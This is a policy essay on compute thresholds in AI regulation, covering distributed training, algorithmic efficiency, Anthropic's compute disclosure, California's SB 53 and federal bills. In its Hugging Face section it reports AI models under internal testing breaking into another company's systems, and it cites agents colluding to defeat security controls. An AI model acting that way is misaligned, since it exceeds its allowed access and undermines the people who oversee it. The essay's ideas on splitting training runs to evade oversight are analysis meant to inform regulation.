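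Weak penalties are another problem. Dean and Larsen would first put the accounts in the safety framework that California requires of large developers. The maximum fine there is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI spent on cloud computing every half hour in 2025. They want to move the accounts into financial reports or a stricter law as soon as possible, because executives who mislead investors face more serious consequences.

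### What training at several sites changes

Most of these methods apply to a single building or cloud provider. Kryś and colleagues describe three ways that training across many sites could weaken them.

Developers could divide a run among several providers so that none sees a job large enough to report, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Low-communication training makes this more practical. The developer's legal duties stay the same because a compute threshold applies to the total, but the authority has less evidence of that total. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably recognise these divided runs. Kryś and colleagues think this will be hard unless the providers share information. In 2025, they warned that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly.

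*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using clusters too small to require registration. This conclusion is based on a simulation that extrapolates far beyond any tested scale.

Company-wide accounts work better than a register of clusters when a company trains a model across several sites, because they add up its chip-hours wherever it uses them. A register requires finding each site separately, which is one reason the draft treaty also restricts research into distributed training.

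Decentralised training could also spread capability to more people, because groups that could never afford a large cluster might pool their computing resources. Post-training is especially easy to do this way. Better monitoring would not change much, since the authority might know who had trained a model and still have no law to apply if the compute was below the threshold. For now the effect is limited, as even Covenant-72B is far below the EU's threshold.

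The third concern is that nobody may be able to stop a run. A regulator that finds a dangerous run in one company's data centre can order the company to stop it. In a network with no central coordinator, the run could continue after some of the owners left, and no single person could end it. Kryś and colleagues consider this worse than publishing a model's weights, because running a published model for many users still takes a cluster that someone can shut down. No existing project is that decentralised.

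### Is it urgent?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think fears about decentralized training are overstated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports their view that only around a dozen companies own enough compute to train a frontier model, even if they spread the training across many sites. A government can track the chip purchases of a dozen companies. Cloud providers know which customers rent a lot of computing power, and sharing that information could reveal customers who split their work between providers. Very large data centres and the construction of fibre links between them would remain hard to hide.

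This argument is convincing for frontier models, because a company like OpenAI cannot obtain a million chips in secret. It is less convincing for the legal thresholds, which stay fixed as frontier training runs grow. Companies outside the five largest owners already have enough chips for many runs of 10²⁶ operations, so there are many more than a dozen possible developers. The point about fibre also applies only to training that needs very fast links, and Covenant-72B was trained without them.

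Transformer also cautions that developers will have less need for huge sites and visible cables if reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of making a model. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the outlet that this was highly uncertain.

### Would decentralisation lower the risk?

Alexander Long of Pluralis Research argues that a model many people train together is more transparent than one a company trains behind closed doors, that its contributors share control over it, and that more people have access to it. He accepts that no one could halt such a run alone, which he has called the "no-off" problem. His company develops decentralised training, so he has an interest in this view, but his argument about openness has some merit. A regulator could watch an open project from its first day, while the only outside sign of a company's run might be its electricity use.

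The next project might choose not to be open, though. Even if it is, people who can watch it may not be able to intervene. Sharing control among thousands of contributors makes it less likely that one person will misuse a model, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct.

Kryś and colleagues see two other benefits. Models that their contributors own collectively could reduce the power of a few large companies. People and organisations could contribute private data without sending it to anyone, by training on it where it is stored and sharing only the changes to the model. A group of hospitals could use patient records this way. Kryś and colleagues take no overall position for or against decentralisation. They think governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralised models stay far enough behind the frontier for defences to keep up.

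### Responses and their cost to ordinary owners

Barnett (2026), also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should act sooner, because they may one day decide to restrain AI and find that they no longer have the means. Once large numbers of untracked chips have spread around the world, collecting them would be very hard. Most of the measures in the paper would affect people who have no plans to train a frontier model.

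Controls could limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed, since training a large model takes a lot of memory, but running one does too. The leading open models each take up about a terabyte, so the draft treaty's limit of 1.28 terabytes would leave room for only one copy. A small company could have to register just to run an open model on its own machines, which it might do to keep its customers' data private.

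If a memory limit were not enough, governments could lower the size threshold for registration. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as an option. A lower threshold would require more university departments and small firms to register, and unregistered machines are hardest to find at these sizes. Barnett acknowledges that it would make tracking more difficult and more intrusive.

Internet providers could look for traffic patterns that suggest distributed training. This seems the worst option, because it would mean monitoring the connections of people who own no AI chips, and Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might evade it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also rates it as probably ineffective and describes chip tracking, whistleblowers and ordinary detective work as more promising.

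Location tracking has a better chance of working. Barnett would build it into the next generation of AI chips and make it impossible to turn off, so that a chip would run only if it could prove its location. Honest owners would notice little unless the connection or the checking service failed, in which case their chips would stop. Laboratories that keep their computers off the internet for security would need an exemption, which smugglers would also want.

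Barnett also suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers to cloud services. Most of them would still get the computing power they need, and the chips would stay in a few large data centres that are easy to track. But the buyers would have to trust Amazon, Google or Microsoft with their data and accept their prices. The policy would also strengthen these companies, whose power decentralisation is meant to reduce.

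Monitoring would become more burdensome as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to one H100 in about two and a half years to remain equally strict. The limit would then have to cover consumer machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

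## Checking whether the threshold still catches capable models

Better training methods weaken a threshold on models just as they weaken a limit on clusters. Even if every developer counted its FLOP correctly and reported on time, the law could still miss the models it was meant to catch. To check, a regulator would rank recent models by capability, look up the training compute of each, and see which strong models fall below the threshold and which weak ones lie above it. Finding the compute is harder than ranking the models because most developers keep it secret, so until December 2026 such a check depended largely on outside estimates.

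### How well compute predicts capability

Scaling laws for loss describe how well a model predicts text, which does not by itself make the model dangerous. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) fitted benchmark results, rather than loss, directly to the training budget. They found that log accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular tests. The law holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, so it mainly describes a developer scaling up a single training recipe.

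Compute and benchmark performance are also related across developers, though less closely. When Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. The error can be much larger for individual models. Consilience, for example, used about 3.5 times as much compute as LLaMA-2-7B but scored far lower on MMLU.

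The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made this looseness her main objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that the relation between compute and risk changes over time, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what people get out of a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker points to real problems but misjudges what thresholds are for, since a first filter needs only a rough correlation. They also think the correlation might weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

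The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Among models built in the same year with similar methods, compute is a decent guide to which are strongest. But a legal threshold written with 2023 models in mind also has to apply to 2026 models, and Hooker's objection to that comparison gets stronger every year. Some risks have never followed compute closely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

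### How efficiency moves the line

If training methods become g times as efficient each year, a capability that once took C₀ operations takes

C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

after t years. At a factor of three a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, what took 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. The American figure of 10²⁶ dates from October 2023. By the same arithmetic, a model that would have needed that much compute then needs about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in December 2026. A developer could do the run in 100 days on fewer than 1,000 H100s, for about $6 million in rent at $2.60 an hour.

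Some newer estimates are higher. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress to algorithms. If the rest came from compute growing fourfold a year, even the lower share would imply an efficiency gain of about eightfold. These are guesses, but the choice among them matters a great deal:

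| Efficiency gain per year | What took 10²⁶ FLOP, one year later | Two years later | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |

In November 2026 OpenAI published better evidence of a speed-up. It measured the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

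Larger training runs also lower the loss, so better methods may not explain all of the faster decline. But if compute had been the only cause all along, and had been growing fourfold a year, a sevenfold faster decline would require it to grow by 4⁷, or about 16,000-fold, a year under a power law like the one Kaplan and colleagues measured. No company's hardware is growing nearly that fast, so most of the change probably comes from better methods or better data. It is less clear how far the change carries over to other tasks, because the sample contains only OpenAI's code.

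The formula above assumes that an improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues challenged this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tested important innovations of the past decade on small models and reproduced only a small part of the gain earlier studies had reported. Much of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grows with compute, so developers with more compute benefit more from it.

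In a hypothetical example from Davidson, mixture-of-experts designs save only 10 per cent of compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. In another, a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train its best model one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient, but at the earlier, smaller scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks this dependence on scale has little effect on companies' own estimates, since they probably measure progress every few months and their training runs grow little in between.

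The smaller-scale figure is the relevant one for a legal threshold, because a regulator wants to know what a developer can do below the threshold, where a method that helps only in enormous runs is of little use. After two years, a gain of 3.3 times a year would reduce the compute needed to match a 10²⁶ run to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold. A gain of 2.5 times a year would reduce it to 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is still above the threshold. Davidson made up his numbers to illustrate the method. Real ones would have to come from the companies, and he asks them to publish the data.

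### More developers, and the same ones in front

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of cheaper and more efficient training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Over time, more developers can afford to train a model with a given capability (the access effect), and the developers with the most compute use the same improvements to train more capable models (the performance effect). A dangerous new ability should therefore appear first at one of the largest developers and reach the others later.

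How long a small laboratory takes to match a large company's current model depends on how fast compute budgets grow. Suppose the company can use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and the laboratory 10²⁴. If efficiency triples each year and their budgets stay the same, the laboratory needs 4.2 years. If both budgets also grow fourfold a year, it needs a little under two years. By then the laboratory is using about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company 1.3 × 10²⁷. The laboratory's model is as capable as the company's earlier model, which was above the American threshold, but only the EU's threshold covers it.

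If new methods bring larger gains in big runs, the laboratory falls further behind than this, because it gets less out of each one. That would be mildly good news for anyone relying on the largest developers to reach new capabilities first.

The lag gives governments some time to prepare. They can study a dangerous ability at a few large companies before it spreads, but only if they know about those companies' models. A compute threshold alerts them when the company with the most compute uses a lot of it to train a single model. That company may instead use its extra compute to run thousands of experiments and learn how to train a strong model with less compute. It would still lead, but none of its training runs would be large enough to exceed the threshold.

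### Gains that need no larger first run

*Beyond Training* cites four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos think a developer could get frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model runs. Distillation, reinforcement learning and inference compute are worth discussing separately because the law treats them differently.

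Distillation saves compute because the student doesn't have to discover by trial and error what its teacher has already worked out. DeepSeek tested this in its 2025 paper on the R1 reasoning model. The company fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had generated. The student scored 72.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, it scored 47 per cent. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, each pass through them took only

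6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Distillation mainly spreads capabilities that a teacher model already has, so a threshold can cover the model in which a capability first appears but miss the student models trained from it. This gap is serious if the concern is how many people can use the capability, but less so if the aim is early warning, provided that the teacher was above the threshold and its developer reported it to the authorities.

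Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable than any its developer has trained before. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper, compares models by their pretraining loss, which does not reflect this second stage. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic's internal capability index scores them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later o3, which normally means a better model, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

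Epoch AI runs a public index on a similar scale, where o1 scores 142.7. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At the slower rate, the 15.5-point rise from GPT-4o to o1 would have taken more than two and a half years.

The timing of the wider speed-up makes it harder to attribute to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the start of the speed-up to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was on the market. Its later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Kaplan's comparison is more convincing because it holds the quality of the first run nearly constant.

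In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total and at most about 14 per cent in the largest language-model case they knew of. That was reasonable at the time, but a rule written that way would now leave out the reinforcement learning that separates o3 from GPT-4o. The EU and California both count reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid their thresholds by moving compute into it. A developer can still train a capable model below those thresholds if a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds more capability than a FLOP of extra pre-training.

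Inference compute lies outside every total. A model may do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10²⁴ if the model works this way. That hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement, but the extra computation is easy to afford. A model with 30 billion active parameters could be trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and it uses about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token it generates. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each take

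(6 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed can generate the hundred answers in two and a half minutes. Generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would take less than half an hour and cost about a dollar. Doing this for millions of users would be expensive, but someone with one dangerous problem to solve could easily afford it. They would still need a way to tell which of the hundred answers is right.

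Caputo (2025) anticipated much of this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. In January 2025 he warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the path to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference. He also cited growing evidence that gains from pre-training might be stalling. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 are evidence against a stall, because they show pre-training improving faster than before. But regulators can no longer infer that improvement from the size of the run.

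### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish said that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but that the issue had become too important to keep secret.

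This is the most direct evidence so far that the American threshold misses capable models. It comes from a developer that knows its own compute totals, and it concerns models at or near the frontier when they were released. The EU's threshold is more likely to catch them, since a model can be well below 10²⁶ and still above 10²⁵. But "considerably less" could also mean that some fall below both.

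McCandlish did not name the models or give their totals, and the strongest could be exceptions to "most". Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶. He guesses that the models below 10²⁶ include several versions of Claude Opus, a line of smaller models.

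Unreleased models are missing as well. The figures Kaplan published the same day include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A statement about released models doesn't indicate how much compute those three took to train, although SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

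According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether they include the compute used for private synthetic data or any larger teacher model. Nesov speculates that one version of Opus may have learned partly from the much larger Mythos. If so, a run below 10²⁶ would depend on another above it, and a newcomer would find Anthropic's efficiency harder to match than it seems. He also suspects that Anthropic continues training the same base model from one version to the next. California's rule counts the compute from every stage, so counting only the latest stage would give too low a total.

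Even with these gaps, the disclosure makes several outside estimates look too high. Nesov had put the first training run of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has now lowered his guess. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model that McCandlish's statement doesn't cover, was 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 also looks less likely now. Before the disclosure, the only evidence against it was a shortage of public data.

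Anthropic stayed below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold even though it could afford to cross it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That rate is enough to pay for many runs above the threshold. This fits the idea that a leading company's advantage can show in its total compute and the number of experiments it runs, while its individual models stay fairly small.

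backslashN calls the news very bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. If frontier training takes less hardware than their authors assumed, then a secret project needs less as well. Nesov answers that it depends on where dangerous capabilities begin. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, or 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. His inputs are guesses. At a threefold gain each year, though, the same model would need fewer than 3,300 H100s two years later, which is below the sizes that Scher and colleagues are confident of finding.

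### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also linked the 10²⁶ threshold to an actual gap in coverage. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days and that none of the incidents triggered California's SB 53. OpenAI disclosed its own incident voluntarily. There are three possible reasons SB 53 did not require a report, and each would call for a different amendment.

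The models may have been trained with too little compute for SB 53 to apply. Its duties concern frontier models, and a California State Assembly analysis records that amendments to the bill deliberately excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Although OpenAI could be a frontier developer because of another model, an incident involving a model below the threshold would still fall outside the law. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had kept the incident out of scope. He also said that Anthropic cannot know other developers' training figures, so he would need to get them from OpenAI or the state. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train the two models.

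The state's public statements leave unclear whether SB 53's compute threshold excluded the incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that officials said the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which could mean the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations or how serious an incident must be.

In August, OpenAI responded by asking California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation, which suggests that the company thought the law did not already cover them. The text only partly supports this view. SB 53 covers developers from the start of training, as the National Law Review notes, so they can have duties before they release a model. The transparency report is due only at release, but the duty to report critical safety incidents does not depend on release.

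The definition of such an incident is a more solid obstacle. SB 53 lists four kinds. Two are unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. No public account of the Hugging Face break-in describes anything close to these three.

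The fourth kind comes nearest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that case either way, and breaking into another company's systems is not enough by itself. OpenAI seems to have seen the same gap, since it wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Singer and colleagues also include better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California needs.

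Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill also had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the two models were below that threshold, SB 1047 would have missed them too, so Wiener's complaint makes more sense if the problem was the definition or the stage of testing.

Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. The recommendations followed on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and wider incident reporting among them. Together, these would address all three possible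 gaps, so we cannot infer from them which one mattered in July.

The evidence best supports the explanation that the definition excluded the break-in, since it could have done so whatever the models' size. It is also plausible that the two models were trained with too little compute to fall under the law, especially now that Anthropic has shown how strong a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can be, but only OpenAI's figures could confirm this. If the definition did exclude the break-in, lowering the threshold would have brought the two models under the law without requiring OpenAI to report what they did.

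## Revising a threshold or replacing it

Lowering the threshold to cover capable models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP has a problem that the policy analyst Dean Ball explained in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small firms every year, and legislators have to raise it to spare them. But developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so a raised threshold misses models as capable as the ones it was written for.

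Ball's example is GPT-4, which he describes as a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. If one of these learned from as many tokens as Llama 3.1-405B, it took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP

which is between an eleventh and a sixty-fifth of what GPT-4 probably took.

To keep the cost of crossing it constant, a threshold has to rise by about 30 per cent a year, as fast as chips become more cost-effective. To keep covering models of the same capability, it has to fall by a factor of three a year, if the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite is right. If both thresholds started at 10²⁶ in October 2023, then by December 2026 the constant-cost threshold would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ and the constant-capability threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁴, almost 70 times lower.

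Ball concludes that compute thresholds are fine for getting the four or so largest developers to talk to the government for a few years, but unsuitable for a lasting law that imposes costs. He also doubts that regulating models is a good idea under any threshold. A legislature that wants to regulate models anyway has about six ways to deal with the dilemma he describes.

### A lower number and a size test

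Anthropic's proposed *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The low compute threshold allows for more efficient training methods, and the financial thresholds exempt small firms.

Unlike the state laws, this would cover large companies whose best models were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also impose the full duties on a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing, which counts as small under the states' revenue test. A start-up or non-profit that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer be covered at all if it stayed under both money limits.

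The new figures are harder to measure than they look. The state laws count all revenue, but Anthropic counts only revenue from AI, so a search company could attribute its advertising income to search. It could also book part of its research as product engineering.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is far too low. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Sacks responded on X that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that leading models are trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the threshold. Smaller developers would face costs that rich laboratories can easily absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs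 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

This leaves out the size test. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, calls the company's draft bill a translation of the June framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the draft keeps the framework's money limits, it would cover a start-up only once the company was no longer small by any ordinary standard. A start-up that spends $40 million a year on research would have to triple its spending every year for about three years to reach $1 billion.

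New information has also weakened the comparison with 10²⁷. Four days after Sacks made it, McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of the most capable models in the world were therefore trained with less than ten times the compute of Anthropic's proposed threshold.

Sacks has a stronger case against the word "develop". The framework's scope clause leaves open whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has developed it. If it has, a software firm with $600 million in AI revenue would come under the rules by adapting Llama 3.1-405B, which had already taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Many established Silicon Valley companies could be in that position. A one-third rule like the EU's would exempt most of them.

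Anthropic says that it would carry more of the burden than most companies. In August, Sacks had accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, reports Amodei as saying that the company tries to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies. The lower threshold supports this claim, since it would probably cover Claude models that the state laws do not. But an audit takes a larger share of revenue from a company that has just passed $500 million than from Anthropic, so the proposal could still help Anthropic against its mid-sized rivals.

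According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that a $500 million exemption spares them the work of compliance. Their objection is plausible if large customers start asking every supplier for documents that the law requires only from the largest suppliers.

### Thresholds that move by themselves

A law can also raise its own threshold on a schedule. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 used a similar mechanism, a $100 million cost test like the one in New York's original law. Such a test raises the compute threshold as compute gets cheaper, but at 2026 rental prices it would not yet have exempted any run above 10²⁶ operations.

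A rising threshold first exempts the developers with the least money. If the law defines the threshold by cost, someone has to decide what price of compute to use. At the two rental prices reported for 2026, $100 million buys either 5.6 × 10²⁵ or 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer would naturally choose the lower price because it allows more compute under the threshold. A simple timetable avoids this problem because nobody has to measure anything, and a developer can exploit it only by waiting for the threshold to rise.

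But a timetable for raising the threshold depends on a forecast of how fast training compute will grow. If a legislature had decided in 2023 to raise a threshold of 10²⁶ fourfold a year, in line with the growth of leading models, the threshold would now be about 7 × 10²⁷. That is some 15 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run, so the law might cover nobody. Raising it by 30 per cent a year would give 2.3 × 10²⁶, which Grok 4 exceeds but most of the year's Claude models do not.

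Regulators can tie the threshold to the largest training run so far instead of forecasting how much compute future models will use. For example, a rule could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, which would be about 15 new models a year by Kumar and Manning's forecast. When someone trains a new largest model, the threshold rises and smaller developers drop out of the rule's coverage.

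The regulator would need to know the size of the largest training run, which its developer may not have published. If Grok 4 is the largest, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Sacks is right about 10²⁷, the threshold is 10²⁶. A developer planning a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP couldn't tell whether the law applied to it.

Deliberately raising a relative threshold to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $3.6 billion in rented compute. Exaggerating would cost much less, since a laboratory could claim a larger run than it had done and so bring its other models under the threshold. The regulator would therefore have to audit claims that were too high as well as those that were too low. The most serious problem is that a relative threshold depends on the assumption that the leading laboratories have the largest runs, which Anthropic's figures weaken.

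### Regulating the company

A company's total spending is harder to hide than the size of one run, and it also pays for the experiments that let a developer train a strong model cheaply. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes partway towards regulating by total spending. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

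The bill starts from the same 10²⁶ operations as the state laws and likewise counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts developers by money, measured together with their affiliates over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report, incident reports |
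| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Auditors check whether a large developer follows its own framework. For a very large developer, an outside assessor must also judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which the state laws leave the company to decide. Penalties reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

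The spending threshold for large developers averages a third of a billion dollars a year, so it would cover a heavily funded start-up well before Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion a year would. But a developer has to exceed both the spending and revenue thresholds, so a laboratory that has spent $5 billion and earned nothing stays in the lowest tier. The state laws have the same weakness, with higher thresholds.

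The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is a bigger problem. A company could spend $10 billion on AI, train a dozen excellent models with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and have no duties under the bill. The power to suspend a model in an emergency has the same threshold. A test based purely on the company would drop the threshold and apply the duties to every model trained by a company that spends heavily on AI. Anthropic would then be covered however efficient its methods became, but a small developer with one dangerous model would not.

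Accountants can measure spending better than outsiders can estimate FLOP, although a company can still arrange its finances to stay under a threshold. The bill counts amounts that a developer has "paid or incurred", so computing time donated by a backer may not count. Its definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the definition excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, so a parent could train its models in such a subsidiary without adding its own revenue to the total. This looks like a drafting error that Congress could fix with one sentence.

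A rule could also use total compute if companies kept the kind of audited accounts that Dean and Larsen propose. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest using such accounts to restrict what companies do with their chips. At least 70 per cent of a company's compute might have to serve outside customers, and another 25 per cent might go to safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 5 per cent was about 87,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The limit would severely reduce the number of experiments a company could run but still let it train one very large model.

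### Measuring capability

Since legislators care about what models can do, they could base the duties directly on capabilities. According to *thoughts on sb 1047*, an early version of SB 1047 tried this by covering a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations if its developer expected it to match the performance of a 2024 model above that level. This was meant to account for better algorithms. But no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ by July 2024, so developers would have had to compare their plans with the likely scores of a model that might not exist.

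Anthropic's framework says that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* finds that OpenAI's framework, published eight days before Anthropic's, gives much more detail on overriding state laws than on measurement methods or threshold definitions. This is a serious gap, because a capability rule consists almost entirely of those methods and definitions.

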